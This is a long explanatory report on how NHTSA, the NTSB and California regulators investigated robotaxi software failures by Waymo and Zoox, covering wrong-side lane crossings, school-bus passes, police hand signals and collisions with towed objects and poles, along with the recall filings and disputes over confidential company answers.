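Regulators use the exact software version to tell whether ten similar events came from one persistent fault or from several that engineers have already fixed. Waymo also had to list relevant design changes since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. Several changes aimed at lane crossings would suggest that its engineers had known about the problem for some time.

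Records of remote assistance matter because a remote agent may have suggested the wrong path. If so, the remedy could be to change the agents' training or the interface they use, and NHTSA asked separately how Waymo designs and changes that interface. By 2026 the agency's questions had become more specific. In PE26001, it asked when the car had requested help, where the remote staff were and how long the transmission delay was.

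NHTSA also asked for documents on when a car may use a lane it should keep out of when its normal lane is free, such as an opposing lane or a bike lane. Investigators could use them to tell whether the fault lay in Waymo's rules or in the software's failure to follow them, since the two look identical on video. If the rules allowed a 30-second pass of a moving crowd, the car did what its designers intended and the rules need changing. If the rules forbade it, engineers have to find out why the software didn't follow them.

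Finally, the agency asked for the monthly miles driven in each area from July 2021 to June 2024, with and without a human supervisor aboard. Bystanders' videos don't show total mileage, but with these figures and the incident counts, NHTSA could estimate how often per mile Waymo's cars were known to have driven in opposing lanes, and whether that rate was falling. Neither Waymo nor the agency appears to have published the rate.

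### From a letter to a recall order

Federal law authorises NHTSA to conduct any investigation it needs to enforce vehicle safety law, and to demand reports. A company that does not answer promptly and fully risks a court injunction or a civil penalty. In 2024 the maximum penalty was $27,168 per violation per day, up to about $135.8 million for a related series. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that cap, so the cap matters only when many violations run at once. The penalties in these letters are for failing to answer, not for Waymo's driving on the wrong side of the road.

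An audit by the transportation department's watchdog, DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), lists five stages in the defects office's work: data collection, data review, issue review, investigation and recall management. An investigation usually starts as a preliminary evaluation, which the office may close or upgrade to an engineering analysis. According to older NHTSA presentation slides, after an upgrade staff test components, inspect vehicles and send more letters, including some to other manufacturers. A panel of the agency's own experts reviews the result.

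If the case goes forward after the panel's review, the office's director can send the company a letter requesting a recall. If the company refuses, an associate administrator can make an initial decision that a defect exists. The agency then holds a public meeting before its head makes a final decision and orders a recall.

Most of this process was never used with Waymo, which filed its recalls while the case was still a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA can encourage an early recall just by asking about it. In the school-bus investigation, Tanya Topka, the director of the defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a software fix and planned to file a recall for it.

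NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18. PE24016 took more than 14 months and did not get past the preliminary evaluation. Motor1 reports that the auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found 33 had missed their deadlines, though the target for a preliminary evaluation was then only 120 days.

A slow investigation has different consequences for software than for brakes. A faulty brake hose stays on the car until somebody replaces it, so the danger lasts as long as the investigation does. Waymo kept changing its software during NHTSA's investigation. It began installing the release that dealt with gates and chains on 7 November 2024, and every car had it by 26 December. Waymo filed the recall the following May, when none of its cars still had the recalled software. Meanwhile, the fleet had grown from about 444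 cars to over 1,500.

Waymo's fix reached the public months before the paperwork, but investigators spent much of the case examining versions that the company had already replaced. New versions can also introduce new errors.

### How PE24016 ended

NHTSA closed its Waymo investigation without further action, citing two recalls and its own analysis of the available data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). One recall followed a collision with a utility pole, and the other covered chains, gates and similar barriers.

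By then, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the case had grown to 367 reports, including 109 of crashes, one of which had caused an injury. Much of the increase from 22 probably came from the June letter, which made Waymo search three years of records for similar events, so the increase does not show that the company's driving had got worse.

The two recalls seem to account for only 17 of the 109 crashes. In its report on gates and chains, Waymo counted seven collisions that NHTSA had cited and nine more that Waymo had disclosed itself. The other was the collision with the utility pole. That count may be too low, and the same software updates may have prevented other kinds of collision. Some of the others may also have been scrapes with parked cars that NHTSA considered too minor to pursue. The published accounts of the closure do not cover how NHTSA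 dealt with the remaining crashes.

Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a law firm's update for the industry, described the outcome as "finding no systemic safety violations". This is probably too generous, because Shepardson's account contains no such finding and the firm gave figures from the start of the case (22 incidents and no injuries). Closing a preliminary evaluation means that the agency has decided not to take that case further, which does not clear the company of violations.

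Regulators can establish more by the time they close an investigation when the behaviour is easy to measure. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) closed a case that began three days before Waymo's. Zoox cars had braked unnecessarily hard, and other road users had run into them. The agency asked for data on hard braking above set thresholds and concluded that the system had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. It then reviewed data from Zoox showing that the problem had been resolved after a software update, but reserved the right to act again if circumstances changed.

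Inappropriate centre-line crossings are harder to count automatically than hard braking, which can be checked against a threshold. Whether a crossing was appropriate depends on what was blocking the car's lane, what was coming and how long the car stayed out. Waymo could still count every stay of more than ten seconds in an opposing lane, before and after an update, and have people review each one. A large drop would be good evidence of progress.

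### What was settled about opposing lanes

The public record settles very little. The recall report on gates does not mention opposing lanes, and the other recall concerned a pole. NHTSA had asked Waymo about its rules for using those lanes, so the agency may have seen evidence that the error was rare or that the company had fixed it. It may also have decided that crossings without a crash did not justify more of its staff's time. NHTSA describes a defects office of just over 90 people, who deal with every make of vehicle in the country. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

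Waymo's cars were still making the error, though, as the later clips from Austin and Inglewood show. NHTSA also would not have had to wait for a head-on crash, because a manufacturer can recall software over the risk of one. Zoox, for example, has filed a recall because its cars crossed lane lines near intersections.

A recall might not have fixed Waymo's lane errors either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behavior around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). A recall query examines whether an earlier recall covered enough vehicles and whether it worked. This one examines whether Waymo's 2025 software recall worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

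### Questions without answers

NHTSA removes confidential and private material from its investigation files before publishing them, sometimes leaving little but its questions. The 20-page public version of Waymo's response in PE26001, the Santa Monica case, reprints the agency's requests but is blank under the response headings.

NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone, what complaints had come from school districts and police, and how the cars recognise groups of children. Readers can see these questions but none of the answers, because nearly all of Waymo's text has been removed.

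Tesla's answers about its robotaxis are even harder to obtain. Before the Austin launch, NHTSA wrote to ask the company how it planned to evaluate its cars for use on public roads. InsideEVs reported that Tesla claimed all of its answers were confidential business information. Its answers from after the launch are also secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that the request for confidentiality covers the whole response, so the public cannot see even the size of the fleet, which Bloomberg listed among the questions.

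### The companies' case for secrecy

In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter from a separate case that November, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the material it had submitted secret permanently. Tesla argued that its answers reveal how its software works, what data its vehicles record and send, and how its staff identify and investigate incidents. It said competitors could use them to improve their own products without paying for the research, and "nefarious actors" might use them to smear the brand. It added that vehicle identification numbers could be used to identify individuals.

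Tesla based its request for confidentiality on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. It quoted the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media, under which commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The test as quoted does not include the public's interest in the answers. Tesla also pointed out that it regularly asks for such treatment and that NHTSA has a long history of granting it. Because past practice counts under the test, each successful request makes the next one easier to defend.

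The competitive argument for confidentiality is convincing for some of the evidence. A second-by-second rendering of planned paths and forecasts would teach a rival a lot about how Waymo's planner balances distance from a cyclist against staying in lane. Confidentiality may also get the agency its evidence sooner, because a company that expects its answers to stay private has less reason to contest every request.

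The case for confidentiality is much less convincing for basic facts. Nobody could learn how to build a robotaxi from how many times Waymo's cars drove in opposing lanes, on what dates and in which cities, or whether a remote agent was involved. Monthly mileage by city might reveal a little about a company's expansion plans, but publishing quarterly totals instead would solve that. Vehicle identification numbers are easy to black out individually. NHTSA already requires a company that claims confidentiality to supply both a complete version and a public version with the confidential parts redacted.

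Publishing both the error count and the mileage seems better than publishing neither, although some people would certainly quote the count alone as a smear. Without either figure, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can judge whether the agency was right to close investigation PE24016.

### Who else can investigate

The NTSB investigates the causes of individual accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall or take a fleet off the road. It can still reveal facts that stay hidden in a defect case, such as the remote agent's mistake in the school-bus incident that Senator Markey's office cited. Waymo's answers to NHTSA about remote assistance in Santa Monica, by contrast, are not public. But the NTSB takes on relatively few road cases and will never investigate most wrong-side crossings.

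States decide who may operate on their roads, and California divides that job between two agencies. The Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service, so Waymo sent its January 2026 filing to the commission's consumer protection and enforcement division. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits to test and deploy driverless cars.

*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) summarises the rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, which the agency calls the most comprehensive in the country. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one. Ordinary cars must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

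Fifty thousand miles is a short test. In 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet covered 50,000 miles in a little over four hours. If a car drove into an opposing lane once in a million miles, a 50,000-mile test would have about a 5% chance of catching it. The mileage rule can therefore catch a system that is plainly unready, but it will probably miss rare failures, which then have to be found in the safety case or later, on public streets.

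After deployment, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, which is a more flexible power than a recall. In principle, the department could keep a fleet off a few streets where its cars had been turning into oncoming traffic. It can also act quickly. For example, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department had found an "imminent hazard".

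Companies must report mileage, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking to the DMV, as well as collisions. The department's summary does not list wrong-way driving among the new measures. The department also requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. New standards cover the training and qualifications of remote staff.

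| Investigator | Main concern | Strongest power | What would bring a wrong-side crossing to its attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Defects in vehicles and their software | Ordering a recall | A crash report, a complaint or a video |
| NTSB | Causes of selected accidents | Recommendations only | Usually a serious accident |
| California DMV | Permits for driverless cars | Restricting or suspending a permit | A police notice or a collision report |
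| California Public Utilities Commission | Carrying paying passengers | Withholding permission to carry them | A problem with the passenger service |
| California police | Traffic violations | A notice to the manufacturer | An officer who sees it |

### A ticket with no driver

Until July 2026, police in California could cite a driverless car only for parking violations because state traffic law applied to human drivers, according to AutoSpies. It gives the example of a San Bruno officer who watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025. Arizona already let officers cite a driverless car's owner.

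Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who observes an alleged traffic violation can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. The officer can tell the car's remote operator and leave the notice where the registration papers are kept, or hand it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address.

The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. An officer who believes the car's behaviour put people at risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Driving towards oncoming traffic seems to qualify.

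KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* calls these notices tickets, but California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) does not mention a fine. A company that fails to forward a notice can face restriction, suspension or loss of its permit, which is a much bigger threat to a business of Waymo's size than the cost of a traffic ticket.

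The notices may be most useful as data. A police officer can now put a wrong-side crossing on record with the state even if the car hits nothing. If the DMV publishes the notices, researchers will have an official list of moving violations that does not depend on what people post online. The list will still omit most of the errors on quiet streets at night, because an officer has to see them.

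## Recall filings on lane crossings, school buses and police hand signals

A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States has to send NHTSA a Part 573 Safety Recall Report, a standard form named after the federal regulation behind it. The form covers the number of vehicles, the defect, the danger, the cause, the remedy and a dated account of how the company discovered the problem. NHTSA publishes these reports, while most of what companies tell investigators stays confidential, so the reports are the main public source for a robotaxi company's own explanation of why its software went wrong.

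The recall form suits mechanical defects, such as faulty brakes, better than software defects. Zoox and Waymo both entered 100% as the share of recalled vehicles with the defect, because every car was running the affected software. The number of vehicles in a software recall therefore reflects the size of the fleet. Readers can learn how often the cars made the error only if the company includes a count in its chronology.

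### Sixty-two lane crossings at Zoox

On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a while in front of oncoming traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which Zoox submitted on 22 December, the company then monitored its field data for similar events. By 5 December it had found 62 cases, about 0.6 a day across the fleet, in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. None led to a collision.

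Zoox drew this count from its own data, so the count doesn't depend on who was filming. But it is hard to turn into a rate, because the 332 recalled vehicles included both test vehicles with drivers and driverless robotaxis, and the company did not give their mileage or divide the 62 crossings between them. A car that briefly crosses the line on an empty street counts the same as the one on 26 August, and Zoox did not say how many crossings ended with the vehicle stopped in front of oncoming traffic, which it identified as the danger.

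One of the three causes Zoox named was "mislabeled double parked vehicles". This could mean that the software mistook queuing cars for double-parked ones, or the reverse. Only the first reading easily explains an unnecessary lane crossing, because a robotaxi that mistook a double-parked truck for queuing traffic would wait behind it. The first reading also fits the location, since Zoox found the problem at intersections, where queues form.

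Unexpected route changes were another cause. A car positioned for a left turn may receive a new route straight ahead and cut across a lane line to follow it. The Tesla in Austin appeared to do something similar when its navigation display switched between two routes. A safer planner would finish the lawful manoeuvre it had begun, then reroute from the next street.

Zoox also blamed "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic in intersections". For example, a robotaxi might enter an intersection on a green light and get stuck when the cars ahead stop. It will block the cross street when the lights change unless it moves, but crossing the center line to get out may leave it facing oncoming traffic. The car could have avoided both problems by waiting at the stop line until there was space on the far side.

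That solution can create another problem, because a robotaxi that stops late to avoid entering a full intersection may end up on the crosswalk, where pedestrians have to walk around it. Zoox's filing covers only lane lines, so it offers no evidence of how often this happened.

On 7 November, Zoox released an update that dealt with "a portion" of the events. It did not say which portion. A partial fix is unsurprising when one symptom has several causes. Changing the software to recognise a queue would not affect what it does when its route changes, and fixing both problems would not help a car already stuck in an intersection. Zoox developed a second update between 8 and 18 December and installed it on all vehicles in use on public roads on 19 December, 115 days after the wide right turn.

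The filing gives only the total of 62 crossings. Zoox could easily have shown how much the November update helped by also giving separate counts for before and after it. At a constant rate, about 44 of the crossings would have occurred before 7 November and 18 from then on, so a split of, say, 58 and 4 would have been good evidence of improvement. Zoox also wrote that the December update addressed "additional" root causes, which is a weaker claim than saying it addressed all of them.

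### How a prediction update sent Waymos past school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

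Waymo had designed its ADS to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to the company, this feature had been present for some time without causing the problem. The software release of 20 August changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

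| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the defect |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymos receive 12 citations that the company links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens case PE25013 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to install a fix outside the normal release schedule |
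| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo's monitoring caught the first known event without a citation to prompt it. In that event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo finished installing the fix 56 days later. Its engineers had identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in how often its cars passed buses. The last of the 12 citations came three days before the rollout ended. The filing contains nothing about whether Waymo considered going back to the older software in the meantime.

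The public case began with another event on 22 September, or possibly the same one. WXIA-TV in Atlanta aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo came out of a side street towards the right side of the bus and stopped. It then turned right briefly to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front of the bus, and drove away along the bus's left side. On the way, it passed an extended crossing arm near children who were getting off.

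Waymo's explanation fits this manoeuvre quite well. A car whose nose is near the front of a bus would be in the way if the bus were about to leave. The prediction that it was about to leave was wrong because the bus was letting children off, as its stop arm and lights showed.

NHTSA opened its investigation because of that single media report. It reasoned, correctly, that a fleet driving so many miles had probably done the same thing before.

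### Why the old feature became dangerous

An update to one part of the software can make a harmless feature in another part dangerous. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 10 to blocking a priority vehicle and 5 to passing a bus with its stop arm out. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner may not contain any such explicit values. If *p* is the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, waiting has an expected penalty of 10*p*, and the car passes the bus whenever 10*p* is greater than 5.

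With the old predictions, *p* might be 0.1 at a typical school bus, so the penalty for waiting is 1 and the car stays where it is. If the new predictions raise *p* to 0.8, the penalty for waiting is 8 and the car goes. The penalties were wrong all along, but the error had no effect while the estimates of *p* stayed low.

An engineer could fix this by improving the predictions, but the next update might make them less accurate again. Raising the penalty for passing the bus to 50 is more reliable, because the penalty for waiting can never exceed 10, however bad the prediction is. Waymo described this second kind of fix. According to the filing, the updated ADS no longer ranks clearing the way for other vehicles above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

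This is also why tests of the August release could have missed the problem. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average across all road users. Engineers would have had to test the method together with the priority-vehicle feature at a stopped school bus to see the two interact.

Waymo wrote in the filing that no collisions had occurred and that the car's sensors for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" as it passed a bus. This is somewhat reassuring, but a child stepping out from in front of a bus can be hidden until the last moment. A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s² needs 11.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 9 m to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the child appears 5 m ahead, good sensors cannot prevent the collision, so the car has to stop before the child comes into view.

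### What happened in Austin after the fix

By 24 November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from the director of NHTSA's defects office. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times children usually board and leave buses. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the district's total at 20 by early January.

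Waymo's 12 citations are hard to reconcile with these figures. Even if all 12 came from Austin, they leave out at least seven of the district's 19 incidents. Some of those may have had the same cause but led to no citation, like the first known event. Others probably had a different cause. Waymo wrote of "increased rates" of passing buses, which suggests that its cars had sometimes done so before the August update. Fixing the fault in that update would not necessarily prevent those cases.

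Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo publicly said it believed the updates it finished installing on 17 November had "meaningfully improved performance". The company did not claim that the problem was over.

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo met an oncoming school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

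The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

This failure had a different cause from the one in the recall filing. The car stopped, stayed stopped and requested help, so Waymo's November repair may have worked as intended. The human agent, about a thousand miles away, then gave the wrong answer. A strict rule about school buses is useful only if the system correctly identifies when it applies, and here the car relied on the agent for that judgement.

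It is not yet known why the agent answered "No". The view may have been poor, or a flashing light may have been off at the wrong moment, but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, whereas the wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus, so it would make sense for Waymo to require stronger evidence before accepting a "No", such as a second agent's opinion or a check that the stop arm had moved.

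NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, for the criteria by which the ADS or a remote agent decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked how many times each car had encountered one. That number would be valuable, because passing 20 buses in 200 encounters is a far higher failure rate than passing 20 in 200,000. Waymo had until 20 January to answer, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

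Five human drivers broke the same law as the Waymo on East Oltorf Street that morning. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, though the filing gives no rates. Waymos may do this less often than the average driver, but a lower rate does not excuse a fault that can be repaired. Correcting one program used by 3,067 cars is also easier than changing the habits of thousands of drivers.

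### Did the recall work?

NHTSA closed PE25013 in November 2026 and replaced it with the recall query on 2,895 Waymos. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the fix was supposedly complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymos therefore continued to pass school buses after the fix, though it may still have had some effect.

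NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix doesn't show whether the weekly rate fell or rose. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, the period after the fix included roughly 36 weeks of school. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would then have come after the fix. A share of 51% would mean the rate had fallen by about three quarters, while a share of 95% would mean it had risen.

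Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency referred to "a large number of reported incidents" without giving the total. It also reports that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. If so, much of the problem may have been over by spring, perhaps because of later changes to the software or to remote assistance. However, citations are an incomplete measure, since a police officer or a bus camera has to record the violation first. Monthly counts of incidents and of encounters with stopped buses would settle the question.

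### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November 2026, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), something temporarily blocked a Waymo's view of the officer whose directions it was following.

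The recalled Waymo cars may stop correctly for a police officer's hand signal but then enter the intersection without permission, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on NHTSA's notice. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, notes that this appears to be Waymo's whole driverless fleet and that the company had solved the problem before it filed the recall. Waymo finished the update on 6 November.

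A human driver who has been told to wait by a police officer remembers, even when a bus passes between them, that the officer is there and the order still stands. An ADS needs to keep track of both too. If it interprets the scene from scratch several times a second, it may detect only an intersection with a green light once the officer is hidden. This explanation is an inference from the published description, but it fits that description better than the idea that the software ranked some other goal above obeying the officer.

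Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, argues that such failures show that driving is a social activity as much as a matter of following rules. An officer's wave can overrule a red light, and a driver has to judge whether the person waving has any authority. This is a good explanation of why hand signals are difficult, but it does not explain the school-bus failures, since few traffic rules are more explicit than the requirement to stop when a school bus extends its stop sign.

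In both the hand-signal and school-bus failures, the car correctly waited at first but then proceeded too early. It must wait for a bus until the stop arm retracts, and for an officer until the officer waves it on. If the officer is no longer visible, the car should assume for a while that the order still holds.

The car can't wait forever, though, because the officer may have left, and a car that keeps obeying the signal to stop will block the intersection. It could wait for a limited time and then ask a remote agent, but the agent may make a mistake, as the Austin case shows.

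### NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about what he called "a disturbing trend" of driverless cars interfering with police, ambulances and fire engines. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reports that he described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

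Morrison rejected in advance the common defence that emergency scenes are "edge cases", situations so rare or unusual that training data and routine tests do not cover them well. He called the inability to handle such scenes "a functional insufficiency". This seems right for a service on the scale of Waymo's, which Axios reported was operating in 11 US cities. A single driver may go months without passing a working fire engine, but a fleet that provides hundreds of thousands of trips a week will meet them constantly.

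Morrison gave the companies until the end of July to explain how they would fix the problem. Waymo declined to comment to Axios, and the companies do not appear to have published their replies. Zoox's 2026 recall over heavy smoke addressed one item on Morrison's list. At the time of the letter, NHTSA had not opened a defect investigation into the issue. Axios noted that human drivers can face fines or jail for obstructing an emergency operation, but that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for doing the same.

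The letter helps explain why Waymo could not just delete the feature behind the school-bus failures. Without a tendency to clear the way for priority vehicles, its cars would block more ambulances. Waymo has to keep the feature but make staying stopped for a school bus take precedence over it. Even that ranking may not be enough when an ambulance comes up behind a Waymo that is waiting for a bus. A careful human driver might edge aside without passing the stop arm, which takes more judgement than following either rule alone.

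### How far the filings support a common cause

Not all of these failures can be fully explained by a sensible goal, such as not blocking others, overriding a stricter duty. The Waymo school-bus recall is the clearest example of such an override. In describing the remedy, the company effectively admitted that the software had ranked the two duties wrongly. But even there, the ranking did harm only in combination with a bad prediction.

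The Zoox recall supports the idea only in part. Some cars crossed the line while trying not to block cross traffic, which is a sensible goal. But Zoox called those attempts "poorly executed", which could mean that the goal had the right priority and the car carried it out badly. The other causes, mislabelled vehicles and route changes, suggest problems with perception and navigation. Zoox did not divide its 62 crossings by cause, so attempts to keep intersections clear could account for most of them or only a few.

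Waymo used similar language in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones. It blamed "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. The "and/or" makes it unclear whether the ranking was at fault in any particular case. The public accounts of the hand-signal recall suggest a memory problem, and a remote agent's wrong answer preceded the January event in Austin. A wrong ranking of goals is therefore a cause of robotaxi failures, and probably a recurring one, but it doesn't explain most of the cases here.

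Companies also have good reasons to word these explanations carefully, because a recall filing can end up in a lawsuit and a narrow description of a defect makes it easier to declare the defect fixed. Waymo's school-bus filing describes one fault, in one range of software versions, with a start date and an end date. NHTSA's letter defined the behaviour much more broadly, as passing a school bus while its stop arm is out, whatever the reason. The January event in Austin fits NHTSA's definition but probably not Waymo's.

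In the school-bus filing, the "Description of the cause" field is empty. The explanation is under the description of the defect, so anyone who searched only the cause fields of recall reports would miss it. Other filings explain less. In the defect description of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, Waymo writes that a car on a faster road may slow without stopping when it detects a flooded lane, but does not explain why.

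NHTSA does check the forms for some omissions. When it acknowledged the flood recall, it told Waymo to submit an amended report because the company had not described the final remedy, which was still under development. The agency could require companies to state the cause in the same way. It would also help to require them to report how many lane crossings they attributed to each cause before and after each update. Zoox must have had most of those figures when it wrote that its November update had fixed part of the problem.

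## Recall filings on cones, closed lanes, poles, gates and towed objects

Some robotaxi failures begin when the car misinterprets a physical object or does not recognize a temporary change to the road. Waymo filed six recalls for such failures between February 2024 and November 2026. The vehicle counts come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA.

| Reported to NHTSA | Vehicles | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
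| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit a pickup on tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole |
| 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| By 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for floodwater but did not stop |
| 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway work zones |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |

### A pickup facing the wrong way

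On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. An empty Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another empty Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo documented the cause in its first recall, in February 2024. The software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions.

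Forecasting software can reasonably rely on which way a vehicle faces, because wheels roll forwards and backwards but not sideways. A common simplified model assumes that a vehicle moves along its heading, so one travelling at speed *v* and facing at an angle *θ* to the lane moves across the lane by *v* × *t* × sin *θ* in *t* seconds. This works well for a car changing lanes but fails for a towed pickup, which follows the tow truck whichever way the pickup faces.

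Suppose the pickup is angled 15° to the lane and moves at 10 m/s. The model would predict that it shifts sideways by 10 × 3 × sin 15° ≈ 7.8 m in three seconds, or more than two lanes. A robotaxi relying on this forecast would treat road that the pickup will still occupy as clear. The numbers are invented and Waymo has not published its forecasting model, but the example shows how a modest angle can produce a large error.

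Engineers can't simply switch to a cruder forecast that assumes everything will keep moving as it has been. It would have been right in this case, but it would be wrong every time a car began to turn. A better safeguard is to compare each forecast with what happens next. In the example, the pickup would be 1.3 m from its predicted position after half a second, and the error would recur at every update, which is good reason for the car to rely less on the forecast and leave more room.

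The second collision deserves as much attention as the first because two cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same object in the same position. A fleet's errors therefore come in clusters, whereas if one human driver misjudges a strange tow, the next may well get it right.

### A tree that stayed 20 metres ahead

Waymo finished updating its fleet for the towed-pickup problem on 12 January 2024. On 13 May, again in Phoenix, one of its cars repeatedly left its lane while following a tree on a trailer. NHTSA included the event in its 2024 list, but Waymo has not publicly explained it, so the cause can only be inferred.

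The software may have treated the towed tree as an ordinary tree, rooted in the ground. Suppose the car was following 20 m behind at 11 m/s (25 mph). It would reach a rooted tree in 1.8 seconds, so it would have to brake or steer round it immediately. A moment later the tree would still be 20 m ahead, because the trailer had moved on, and the software would repeat the calculation. The car would then keep starting to leave its lane.

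The problem with this explanation is that radar and lidar should have shown the tree moving at 25 mph. The software would have had to give more weight to its assumption that trees don't move than to those measurements. It may instead have switched back and forth between classifying the object as a tree and as a loaded trailer, changing the planned path each time. The car's logs would show which happened.

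The pickup update probably didn't give the software a general rule that a towed object moves with whatever is pulling it, because with such a rule the tree should have caused no trouble. However, one event with an unknown cause is weak evidence.

### Detecting a pole and hitting it anyway

Eight days after the tree incident, an empty Waymo on its way to a passenger hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. A car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed stops in less than a metre. The Waymo's software had evidently detected the pole, because Waymo reported in the June recall that the software had given the pole a low damage score, meaning a low estimate of the harm from hitting it.

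A robotaxi needs this kind of estimate because it cannot avoid everything its sensors detect. Lidar also detects exhaust steam, blowing leaves, plastic bags and hedge tips. A car that braked hard for all of them would risk being hit from behind, as Zoox's cars did when they braked unnecessarily.

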